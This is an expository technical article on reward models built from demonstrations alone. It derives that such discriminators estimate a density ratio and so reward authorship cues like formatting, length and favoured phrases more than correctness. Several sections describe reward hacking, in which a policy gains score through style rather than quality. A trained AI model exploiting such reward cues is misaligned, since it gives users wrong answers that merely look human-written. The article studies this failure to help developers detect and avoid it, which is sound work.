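# Reward models that learn to detect machine-generated text instead of judging quality

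## How a reward model is trained from demonstrations alone

A reward model gives a language model's response a single score. After the language model's initial training, developers use the score either to choose among several responses to a prompt or to train the model toward higher-scoring responses. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person marks the best of two or more responses. Developers can also build a reward model without comparisons by collecting examples of good responses, training a classifier to tell them from the language model's own output, and using the classifier's score as the reward. This method is attractive when developers have good examples but no judgements of quality. Its weakness is that the classifier can tell the two groups apart by recognising who wrote a text, regardless of its quality.

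### Policies, rewards and preference labels

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called a *policy*, which is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. A *demonstration* is a response written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) that the developer treats as an example of good behaviour. The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the policy to predict them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. SFT often improves a policy a good deal, but *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) points out that it doesn't give the developer an explicit objective to inspect, use to select responses, or optimise further.

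A reward model supplies that objective. In best-of-N selection the developer samples N responses, scores them and keeps the highest, while the policy's weights stay as they were. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that this can compete with full reinforcement learning, at the price of more computation for every answer. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the ones that did well. Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from sensible text in pursuit of a higher score, so developers usually add a KL penalty:

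$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model (often the policy before this stage), and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while at β = 0 training maximizes only the reward.

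Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for learning $r$ from preferences. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for SFT, which used about 13,000 training prompts, and ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt in a second set of about 33,000 prompts. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the reward model learns to maximise $\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into scores.

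Most of the outputs that the contractors ranked came from OpenAI's own supervised policies. Two samples from one model share a vocabulary, a tone and habits of layout, so authorship cannot explain why one beat the other. They may still differ in length, and annotators may reward length more than they should. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists reward hacking (high scores without the intended quality) among the documented failures of preference-based training, but each label still records a choice that a person made after looking at both responses.

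### The recipe

Wiliński and colleagues give a current version of the alternative, under the name PARED.

1. **Collect demonstrations.** In their main experiment GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child, which gave 4,000 demonstrations.
2. **Sample the policy on the same prompts.** The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Shared prompts matter, because otherwise the classifier could separate the two sets by topic.
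3. **Label the texts.** Every demonstration gets a 1 and every policy sample a 0.
4. **Train a classifier.** The usual name for it is the *discriminator*. Its output $D(x,y)$ lies between 0 and 1, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\log D(x,y)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy samples}}\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)$$

5. **Use the score as the reward.** PARED takes $r = \log D$, for best-of-N or for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

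Each step can be done in different ways. PARED gives the discriminator eight numbers computed from a response, while most other methods give it the text itself. Some teams freeze the discriminator before policy training begins, and others keep retraining it on the policy's newest samples. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends explicitly on which of the policy's responses serve as negative examples in step 2, so a discriminator's score is always relative to a particular version of a particular model.

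At least three forms of step 5 are in use. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses $D$ itself as the reward, for stability. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses the logit, $\log D - \log(1-D)$. The choice doesn't affect best-of-N, because all three forms rank responses in the same order, but in reinforcement learning it changes how much reward the policy gains from a given improvement.

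| $D$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

When the discriminator's output $D$ rises from 0.50 to 0.99, the policy's reward increases by 0.49 if the reward is $D$, 0.68 if it is $\log D$ and 4.60 if it is the logit. The logit keeps growing as the discriminator becomes more certain, so a few very confident scores can dominate an update.

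A reward model is preference-based if somebody judged the responses it was trained on. The loss function alone doesn't show this, so it can mislead. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains its discriminator with the Bradley-Terry formula, exactly as if it had preference data. But each pair contains one response from the teacher model and one from the student, and the teacher's response is always labeled the winner without anyone comparing the two.

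The discriminator is also trained for a different task from the one developers use it for. It learns to tell whether the demonstrator or the policy wrote a text. In best-of-N, every candidate comes from the policy, so the discriminator has to pick the best of the policy's own responses. Wiliński and colleagues raise this point about reranking, and it also applies to reinforcement learning, where the policy again writes everything the discriminator scores. A preference-based model trained on samples from the same policy learns from the same kind of comparison it will later have to make.

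### Origins in imitation learning

The method comes from research on teaching machines to act by example. The oldest approach, behavioural cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to predict what an expert did in a given situation. SFT is behavioural cloning for text, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Behavioural cloning is known to compound errors, because one wrong step leads the learner into situations that the expert's data never covered. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. This handles whole sequences of actions better, but many versions need a full run of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward.

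Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, offered a route that required less computation. One network generates samples, a second learns to distinguish them from real data, and the first learns to produce samples that the second classifies as real. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) applied this approach to imitation by training a discriminator to separate the expert's actions from the learner's and using its output to train the learner on simulated physical control tasks. Several groups later applied the idea to text. Chi and colleagues use it to distil one language model into another, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to reasoning.

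Imitation was the goal in Ho and Ermon's setting, so *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes what their method learns as a surrogate for the similarity between the learner's policy and the expert's. If a simulated walker's movements become indistinguishable from the expert's in every situation, it walks as well as the expert, and the same holds for a language model whose responses match the demonstrator's in every respect. This guarantee applies only when the match is complete. A developer who ranks sixteen imperfect responses by their similarity to the demonstrator's needs the more similar response to also be the better one, and the theory doesn't guarantee that.

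### Why developers want it

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar begin their case for demonstrations with the defects of preference data. Annotators often disagree or guess, particularly when both responses come from the same model and differ little. Good practice is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, which is expensive. Some material, such as medical records, may not leave the institution that holds it, so outside annotators cannot see it. But a hospital already has demonstrations in its doctors' diagnoses and prescriptions, and a company has them in transcripts of its best support staff.

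The other alternative, a verifier, exists only for some tasks. A program can check the product of two integers, but not whether a literature review is useful or an experimental protocol is well designed, which an expert may see at a glance. Bou and colleagues base their argument on this difference between what experts can recognize and what programs can check. One of their experiments uses abstracts of research grants that the U.S. National Institutes of Health had funded. There are many of these accepted examples, but there is no reliable way to score a new abstract.

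Demonstrations are plentiful and cheap when people have already produced them in their ordinary work. But in their later survey, Sun and van der Schaar call it prohibitively expensive to ask users for ideal responses at scale, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write one. Their earlier claim that demonstration data always has higher quality and less noise is also too strong, since a hospital's records, for example, include its doctors' mistakes.

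### What the label leaves out

Suppose a prompt says a recipe for four people uses 300 grams of rice and asks how much six people need. The policy opens with a friendly sentence, calculates 75 grams per person in one bullet point, multiplies by six in the next, bolds the answer of 450 grams, and offers to scale the other ingredients. The human contributor types "half as much again, so 500g", which is wrong. Step 3 of the training procedure still labels the human's answer 1 and the policy's correct answer 0.

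Both labels are accurate, but they record who wrote the text, and nobody labelled its quality. If the rest of the data follows the same pattern, the discriminator will learn to score offhand, unformatted answers above tidy ones with bullet points. If the policy later produces one answer of each kind, the offhand one can get the higher reward even when its arithmetic is wrong.

Experts seldom make such mistakes, so correctness should predict the label 1, though perhaps only weakly. Suppose that 95% of the demonstrations and 85% of the policy's samples are correct, while 5% of the demonstrations and 80% of the samples contain bullet points. On equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, a classifier that uses only correctness identifies the author 55% of the time, while one that uses only bullet points does so 87.5% of the time. The score estimates how much likelier a text is under the demonstrator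 than under the policy, so training rewards whatever predicts authorship, and in this example formatting predicts it far better than correctness does. As the policy improves and makes fewer mistakes, correctness becomes an even weaker predictor.

Bou and colleagues accept that this is what one would naturally expect. They name length, formatting and lexical choice as the cues a discriminator would learn and a policy would then exploit. They argue that a sufficiently capable discriminator, retrained alongside the policy, moves on to deeper properties once the policy has matched the shallow ones. This argument depends on the retraining, so it doesn't apply to a discriminator that stays fixed.

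The problem can also arise when both sides are models. In much of this work the demonstrator is a stronger model: GPT-4 for Sun and van der Schaar, GPT-5-Chat for Chi and colleagues, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Wiliński and colleagues. Two models can differ in style as much as a model and a person do, and Sun and van der Schaar warn that the stronger model's choice of verbs or response format may dominate what the discriminator learns.

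In Chi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o as judge gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an average score of 48.7 on the main test set before any distillation, and gave its teacher 51.7. Performance fell when they skipped the preliminary round of SFT on the teacher's responses, which they attributed to the discriminator telling the two models apart too easily early in training. The three-point gap in scores seems too small to make the models' answers easy to tell apart, and style probably explains much of what the gap doesn't. But average scores from a single judge are a coarse measure, and GPT-4o may have missed real differences in quality.

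## Why the discriminator estimates a density ratio and not quality

The training objective determines what a perfect discriminator would output. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, that output depends only on $p(y\mid x)$, the probability that the demonstrator writes $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability that the policy does. Quality can affect the score only if it makes a response more likely to come from one than from the other.

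### The optimal classifier

Take a training set with equal numbers of demonstrations and policy samples, and consider one response to one prompt. It appears among the demonstrations with frequency $p$ and among the policy's samples with frequency $\pi$, so its contribution to the objective is

$$p\log D+\pi\log(1-D),$$

where $D$ is the classifier's output for that response. The derivative with respect to $D$ is $p/D-\pi/(1-D)$, which is zero at

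$$D^*=\frac{p}{p+\pi}.$$

The contribution is concave in $D$, so this is its maximum. A classifier flexible enough to give every response its own output can reach the maximum for all responses at once, so $D^*$ maximizes the whole objective. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proves this in its first proposition and notes that training the discriminator amounts to estimating the probability that a sample came from the real data. If the demonstrator gives a certain answer 3% of the time and the policy gives it 1% of the time, the ideal output for that answer is 0.75.

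The logit of this output is the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$\log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\log\frac{p}{\pi}.$$

The natural log of the density ratio is zero for a response that both writers produce equally often, 0.69 for one that the demonstrator produces twice as often as the other writer, and −0.69 for one the demonstrator produces half as often. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) describes estimating a density ratio and estimating a class probability as equivalent problems, and calls classification the most popular way to estimate the ratio. Classification is appealing for language because it needs only samples of what a person wrote, and nobody can calculate the probability that the person would write a particular paragraph.

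Unequal classes add a constant. If demonstrations make up a fraction $c$ of the training set, the same calculation gives

$$\log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\log\frac{p}{\pi}+\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Sampling four policy responses for every demonstration gives $c=0.2$ and a constant of −1.39. The constant is the same for every response, so it doesn't change which one best-of-N picks. It matters more in reinforcement learning when the reward is $D$ or $\log D$. A response that both writers produce equally often gets $D=0.2$ instead of the 0.5 it would get with equal sample sizes, and the same improvement changes the policy's reward by a different amount. Real classifiers can also be less accurate than the formula implies. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites simulations by Awaya and colleagues in which unequal sample sizes severely biased the estimated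 ratios.

The score is $\log p-\log\pi$, where $p$ is the demonstrator's probability of giving an answer and $\pi$ is the policy's. Neither term measures quality. If the demonstrator is equally likely to give either of two answers, the one the policy gives less often scores higher because of the second term. The first term is high for whatever the demonstrator usually writes. An answer better than anything the demonstrator would produce has a very small $p$, so its score is low unless the policy is even less likely to write it.

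This argument assumes an unrestricted classifier with unlimited data. Wiliński and colleagues give the same caveat about their own discriminator, which takes eight numbers per response as input and is trained with a penalty on large weights. But if even an ideal discriminator doesn't measure quality, we shouldn't expect a bigger model or more data alone to fix that.

### Pairwise training leads to the same ratio

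Some methods train on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and always label the demonstration as the winner. This changes the loss function, but the ideal score stays the same apart from a constant. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* proves this using only two responses at a time.

Fix a prompt and two possible responses, $i$ and $j$. The training data contains pairs in which the demonstrator wrote $i$ and the policy wrote $j$, with frequency $p_i\pi_j$, and pairs in which the demonstrator wrote $j$ and the policy wrote $i$, with frequency $p_j\pi_i$. When the scores differ by $d=r_i-r_j$, these pairs contribute a loss of

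$$-\,p_i\pi_j\log\sigma(d)\;-\;p_j\pi_i\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest at

$$d=\log\frac{p_i\,\pi_j}{p_j\,\pi_i}=\log\frac{p_i}{\pi_i}-\log\frac{p_j}{\pi_j}.$$

Setting every score to $\log(p/\pi)$ satisfies this condition for every pair. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the difference within each pair unchanged, so the data cannot determine the constant, which may vary between prompts. Scores for responses to different prompts are therefore not comparable. This doesn't matter when choosing among responses to one prompt, or when training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts the average reward for a prompt's responses from the reward of each response.

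The proof assumes that both writers give every response some positive probability. The same loss works differently on real preference data because both responses in a pair come from the same policy, so the pair $(i,j)$ has the same sampling frequency $\pi_i\pi_j$ in either order. These frequencies cancel, and the score difference fits only how often people chose $i$ over $j$. When each pair instead contains a demonstration and a policy sample, the frequencies don't cancel, and the score fits only those frequencies.

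The same paper gives a small numerical example. A teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student does the opposite. The ideal score for A exceeds that for B by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If half of the student's samples are replaced with older ones, from when it gave each answer equally often, the difference falls to 2.01. The two answers and the teacher have not changed, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the drop.

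### Four kinds of answer

A hypothetical example with two traits shows how the ratio treats style and quality. Each answer is in either a human style or a model style, and is either correct or wrong. The human demonstrators use the human style 90% of the time and are correct 80% of the time. The model uses the human style 10% of the time and is correct 60% of the time. The two traits are independent for each writer, so their probabilities multiply.

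| Answer | Human | Model | Ratio | $D^*$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human style, correct | 72% | 6% | 12.0 | 0.92 | 2.48 |
| Human style, wrong | 18% | 4% | 4.5 | 0.82 | 1.50 |
| Model style, correct | 8% | 54% | 0.15 | 0.13 | −1.91 |
| Model style, wrong | 2% | 36% | 0.06 | 0.05 | −2.89 |

Independence also makes the logit the sum of a style term and a correctness term. The style term is $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ for an answer in the human style and −2.20 for one in the model style. The correctness term is $\log(0.8/0.6)=0.29$ for a correct answer and $\log(0.2/0.4)=-0.69$ for a wrong one. Changing the style therefore moves the score by 4.39, while correcting a wrong answer raises it by only 0.98. As a result, a wrong answer in the human style scores more than three points higher than a correct one in the model style.

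Between two answers in the same style, the correct one always scores higher, but learning this barely improves a classifier. Style alone identifies the writer 90% of the time. Adding correctness leaves that figure at 90%, because it never changes which writer is more likely for a given style. The AUC rises only from 0.90 to 0.92, and the cross-entropy loss that training minimises falls by less than 3%, from 0.325 to 0.316. If correctness is hard to detect in the text, a discriminator could ignore it and still come close to the best achievable result on all three measures.

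Best-of-N selection shows how the ideal score affects the answers a user would see. The model is correct 60% of the time without selection. If it writes four answers and the discriminator picks one, the chosen answer is correct 86% of the time. With sixteen answers, accuracy drops to 81%, even though at least one of the sixteen is almost certainly correct. A larger pool is more likely to contain an answer in the human style. In about 19% of pools of sixteen, the only answers in that style are wrong, so the discriminator picks a wrong one.

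The demonstrators here make mistakes in a fifth of their answers, which is a lot for experts. If they were more accurate, the discriminator would give correctness more weight, since an error would then be strong evidence that the model wrote the answer. But they would have to be correct more than 99.2% of the time before the discriminator ranked a correct answer in the model style above a wrong one in the human style. A collection of proofs that mathematicians have checked might reach that level, but a log of customer support conversations almost certainly wouldn't.

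Even then, the discriminator must be able to recognise a mistake. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair programs written for coding competitions, using a training set of 22,000 examples with human repairs as the demonstrations. In one variant, the only reward was the output of a discriminator that they retrained throughout. The policy learned to make small edits, as the human programmers had, but its repairs didn't pass the tests more often.

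This result is a more serious problem for the method than the four-answer example. If all the human repairs pass their tests, the demonstrator's probability of writing a failing program is zero, so the ideal log ratio for a failing program is minus infinity and a perfect discriminator would have rejected every failure. Damani and colleagues point out that a discriminator that had easily learned correctness would have worked as a verifier. Their explanation is that the size of an edit is directly visible in the demonstrations, while correctness is only implicit. So a reward can miss correctness even when correctness dominates the true ratio, because the classifier has learned an easier cue.

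### When the model is better than the demonstrator

If the model in the example improves until it is correct 90% of the time, while the humans stay at 80%, being correct contributes $\log(0.8/0.9)=-0.12$ to the logit and being wrong contributes $\log(0.2/0.1)=+0.69$. A mistake is now evidence that a human wrote the answer, so it raises the score.

| Answer | Model 60% correct | Model 80% correct | Model 90% correct |
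|---|---|---|---|
| Human style, correct | 2.48 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Human style, wrong | 1.50 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Model style, correct | −1.91 | −2.20 | −2.32 |
| Model style, wrong | −2.89 | −2.20 | −1.50 |

The discriminator now gives its highest score to a wrong answer in the human style. Best-of-16 selection with this score would produce a correct answer 70% of the time, while the model is correct 90% of the time without selection. Classification accuracy is still 90%, so the discriminator would look as good as it did before.

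The middle column describes a model that is correct as often as the humans but still writes in its own style. The ratio contains no information about correctness, even though a fifth of the answers are wrong, and style still separates the writers just as well as before. Sun and van der Schaar predicted this kind of failure when they compared ways to choose the negative examples. They warned that reward hacking is more likely when the negatives come from a policy after SFT on the demonstrations than when they come from the original policy, because the fine-tuned policy is closer to the demonstrator in the qualities that matter.

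The problem is most serious for developers of strong models, who may want to use demonstrations from people the model outperforms on part of the task. A doctor's notes might show better judgement than the model's about which test to order, but worse arithmetic in calculating doses. An ideal discriminator trained on those notes would raise the reward for both the judgement and the arithmetic errors, each in proportion to how well it distinguished the doctor from the model.

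### When the ratio is a reward

There is a case in which the log ratio measures quality exactly. It comes from the KL-penalised objective that developers use in reinforcement learning. Take the policy that supplies the negative examples, $\pi$, as the reference model, and let $r$ be a true measure of quality. The policy that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ is

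$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The best policy is the old one with every response reweighted by its quality. To see why, note that the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the chosen policy to $\pi^*$, so it is largest when the two are the same.

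Taking logarithms gives the reward back:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The widely used training method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) relies on this identity between policies and rewards to train a language model on preference pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra. For demonstrations, the identity means that the discriminator's logit equals $r/\beta$, up to a constant per prompt, if and only if the demonstrator's distribution $p$ is $\pi^*$, the negative-sampling policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

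To apply the condition to the four kinds of answer, let quality be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let β be 1.02. The original model was correct 60% of the time. Reweighting it produces a demonstrator that is correct 80% of the time and still uses the human style in only 10% of its answers. The ideal logit is then 0.29 for a correct answer and −0.69 for a wrong one, in either style. A discriminator trained on this demonstrator would identify the writer only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for one trained on the human demonstrators. It would also be a perfect reward, because it would choose a correct answer whenever the model had written one.

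For some demonstrators, the density ratio depends only on quality for a given prompt. Suppose an expert reads the model's drafts and accepts each with a probability $a(y)$ that depends only on its quality. The accepted drafts have a distribution proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\,a(y)$, so the log ratio between accepted drafts and all drafts is $\log a(y)$ plus a constant for the prompt. But the expert has judged the model's responses, so the developer has collected quality labels.

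A human author doesn't meet the condition because people don't write by sampling from a language model and keeping the better results. Under the identity, two equally good responses must have the same ratio. The demonstrator may favour good answers over bad ones, but it must produce equally good answers in the same proportions as the model. In the example, the model gives nine correct answers in its own style for every correct answer in the human style, and for humans the proportions are reversed. People's spelling, sentence length and layout come from their schooling, their trade and the effort of typing, but the ratio counts these habits as if people had adopted them to get a higher reward.

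Defining the reward as $\beta\log(p/\pi)$ always makes the identity hold. The human's behaviour is then optimal by construction, whatever it is, and optimising that reward with the same β brings the policy to the human's distribution, including its style and errors. The log ratio is therefore the right reward if the developer wants to reproduce the demonstrator, but if the developer wants good answers, it is right only to the extent that the demonstrator differs from the model in quality and in nothing else.

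In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) aim to reproduce the data distribution. They improved image generators using the logit of a discriminator that compares real photographs with generated images. They derived the reward whose optimum is the distribution they want, which is the log ratio between data and model. Without using any preference data, they raised the scores from four models of human preference on all four image generators they tested. Photographs suit the method because many visible differences between a generated picture and a real one are defects, such as a malformed face or a distorted vehicle, so moving toward the data also improves the picture. But much of what distinguishes a model's prose from a person's is not a defect in either.

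Beltran-Velez and colleagues nevertheless encountered a similar problem. They warn that a discriminator can separate photographs from generated images by artifacts unrelated to the properties of interest. They compared four designs, and the discriminator they trained from scratch gave the worst results despite reaching 95% accuracy on held-out images. The better designs started from the features of an existing vision model.

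Stronger language models don't satisfy the condition any better than people do, because GPT-5.1 isn't a reweighted version of a small Qwen model. Sun and van der Schaar call this mismatch heterogeneity. They rate it as high for reward models that compare a policy with an outside demonstrator and absent for preference data.

Direct preference optimization doesn't avoid the problem, since it can fit only what the pairs contain. Wiliński and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.1's answers as the preferred responses and the policy's own as the rejected ones. The model trained from the original policy won 46.9% of its decided comparisons against that policy, which is no improvement. The model trained from a policy that had already been through SFT won 82.0%, against 79.0% for SFT alone, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Training on a fixed set of pairs also has weaknesses, so the mismatch between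 the writers may not be the only cause.

### Where the two writers hardly overlap

The derivation assumes that the classifier can learn the true ratio. This is hard when the two writers rarely produce similar texts, which is also when classification is easiest.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with two bell curves of equal width, one centred on $m$ and the other on $-m$. The true log ratio at a point $x$ is $2mx$, a line with a moderate slope. But if the curves are far enough apart and the number of samples is limited, every sample from one lies to the right of every sample from the other. A logistic classifier can then always reduce its loss by making its slope steeper, so the best fit to the data has an infinite slope. In practice, the slope grows until training stops or a penalty on large weights limits it. The resulting scores are large, and their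 size depends more on those settings than on the data. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) gives a simple case in which a classifier separates the samples easily but completely fails to estimate the ratio.

*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls such a gap a density chasm. In its experiments, estimates from a classifier typically worked well when the KL divergence between the distributions was below roughly 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), but were often severely inaccurate when the gap was large enough. In the range the paper examined, sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly. Estimates can also fail below 20 nats. One of the failures in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* involves two distributions that are only 9 nats apart by the standard formula.

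Text can easily cross this threshold. In the four-answer example, the two writers are 1.85 nats apart, nearly all of it from style. A dozen independent traits as revealing as style would add up to 21 nats. Divergence also accumulates over the tokens of a response, so an average of 0.07 nats per token is enough in a 300-token answer. At 20 nats, a typical demonstration is hundreds of millions of times more likely to come from the demonstrator than from the policy, and a classifier can't learn from a few thousand samples whether the right factor is a hundred million or a hundred thousand.

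The effect on a reward model depends on how the developer turns the discriminator's output into a reward. In best-of-N and in reinforcement learning, every response comes from the policy, so when there is little overlap, all of them score very low. If two responses have logits of −10 and −14, both have a $D$ below 0.0001, and using $D$ as the reward gives the policy almost the same reward for each. The logit preserves the difference of 4, but in this region the difference may be an artifact of how the discriminator was fit. This may partly explain why skipping the preliminary round of SFT hurt performance in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

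A developer can check for the problem with a simple plot. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026), which compares populations of biological data, recommends plotting a histogram of the log ratios for samples from each distribution. When the distributions overlap little, the log ratios take extreme positive or negative values. A discriminator's scores would then form two clusters far from zero, with the demonstrations on one side and the policy samples on the other.

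Statisticians have also proposed better estimators. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* estimates a bounded quantity, $2g/(g+1)$, where $g$ is the density ratio, and finds it generally robust to poor overlap and unequal samples. With equal classes this is twice $D^*$, so as a reward it would flatten out in the same places as $D$. These methods may well estimate the ratio more accurately, but the ratio would still only indicate who wrote the text. In the four-answer example, where the ratio is exact, a wrong answer in the human style scores higher than a correct one in the model style.

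### Where the two writers match

When the policy and the demonstrator have the same distribution ($p=\pi$), $D^*$ is 0.5 for every response and the logit is zero. *Generative Adversarial Networks* treats this as the goal of training, because the generator has then reproduced the data perfectly. But a developer can't rank answers with a reward that is the same for all of them. If the model in the example matched the humans in both style and correctness, a fifth of its answers would still be wrong, and the ideal discriminator would give them the same score as the right ones.

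A discriminator with limited inputs can end up giving every response 0.5 long before the policy's text matches the demonstrations. The discriminator that Wiliński and colleagues use takes eight features, their squares and their pairwise products. They show that its best output is 0.5 for every response exactly when each of these quantities has the same average in the demonstrations as in the policy's samples. A policy could match those averages and still reason differently, invent facts or contradict itself, if the eight features didn't capture it.

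A trained discriminator never gives every text the same score, because a finite training sample always contains some accidental differences between human and machine text. When the two distributions nearly match, these accidental differences account for most of the variation in the score. Best-of-N still picks the highest-scoring candidate, but the choice is then close to random.

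## What separates human text from machine text

An ideal discriminator rewards whatever distinguishes the demonstrator's text from the policy's, so a developer needs to know how the two differ. Linguists and detection researchers have measured many of these differences. A *source cue* is a property of a text that reveals who or what wrote it, whether or not it affects the text's quality.

### Length and layout

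Length is the easiest cue to measure. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared human peer reviews of research papers with reviews by 12 language models. The human reviews averaged 155 words, while the models' averages ranged from 194 words for Llama-3.3-70B to 516 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people's answers were the shortest, or close to the shortest, on all three open-ended survey tasks. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) found that models writing in Hindi also used more words, sentences and punctuation marks than people did.

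Human text is sometimes longer, though. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), human abstracts of research papers averaged 189 tokens, compared with 175 for model-generated abstracts and 143 for model-rewritten ones. The rewritten abstracts also varied less in length, with a standard deviation of 21 tokens against 52 for the human ones. If both sets of lengths follow a bell curve, an abstract of 80 tokens and one of 260 tokens are each more likely to be human than rewritten. A discriminator trained on these texts could therefore reward abstracts for being unusually short or unusually long.

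Layout is a strong cue when both texts come from models, as when a developer takes demonstrations from a stronger model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a response. They did this for five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and, separately, for four small open-weight models. They then removed different kinds of information from the responses and trained new classifiers on what remained.

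| What the classifier could see | Five chat models | Four open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 20% | 25% |
| The full response | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or markup | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Markup only, with all the words masked | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Another model's paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
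| Another model's one-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |

Bold text, headers, lists and code blocks were enough to identify the right chat model almost three times out of four. But asking the open-weight models for plain text reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and asking for at most 100 words reduced it to 93.0%. The cues overlap so much that a classifier can still use the others when one is removed.

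*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared human-written scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases of them. The human texts contained more brackets and more very common words such as "the" and "of", while the paraphrases had more commas and longer words.

### Favoured words and openings

Some words and phrases appear far more often in model output than in human writing. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B write 2,000 stories and compared its word and phrase frequencies with human baselines. With function words removed, "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent in the stories as in human fiction, and "voice trembling slightly" was 731 times as frequent. The name Elara was 85,513 times as frequent as in ordinary text. That figure exaggerates the difference because the baseline for single words was a general frequency list,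 in which any fictional name would be rare.

These numbers are density ratios for small pieces of text. If a classifier treated each phrase as independent evidence, a single use of a phrase that the model uses 1,192 times as often as humans do would lower the log ratio by 7.1. That is more than the 5.4 difference between the best and worst answers in the four-answer example.

Most of the phrases that models favour are less extreme, and many would not catch a reader's attention. Paech and colleagues found that some models write "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people do. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the machine corpus and 870 times in the large human corpus. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words of machine-written English.

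The first words of a response are especially informative. Sun and colleagues' classifiers identified the chat model about half the time from a single token, partly because ChatGPT often opened with "certainly" while Claude more often referred to the text in the prompt. In fiction, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) collected the 80 most suspicious story openings in English and Spanish, and human reviewers judged 94% of them clichés of machine writing. The rest were conventions such as "once upon a time". Telling the models to avoid clichés mostly failed to reduce the repetition, and in one condition raised it from 32.5% to 53.8%.

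### Predictable tokens and narrow variety

Early detectors such as GLTR (2019) and DetectGPT (2023) relied instead on models' tendency to write words that a language model rates as likely. *Imitate Before Detect* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this worked because common sampling methods favour high-probability tokens, whereas good human writing often departs from the most likely next word.

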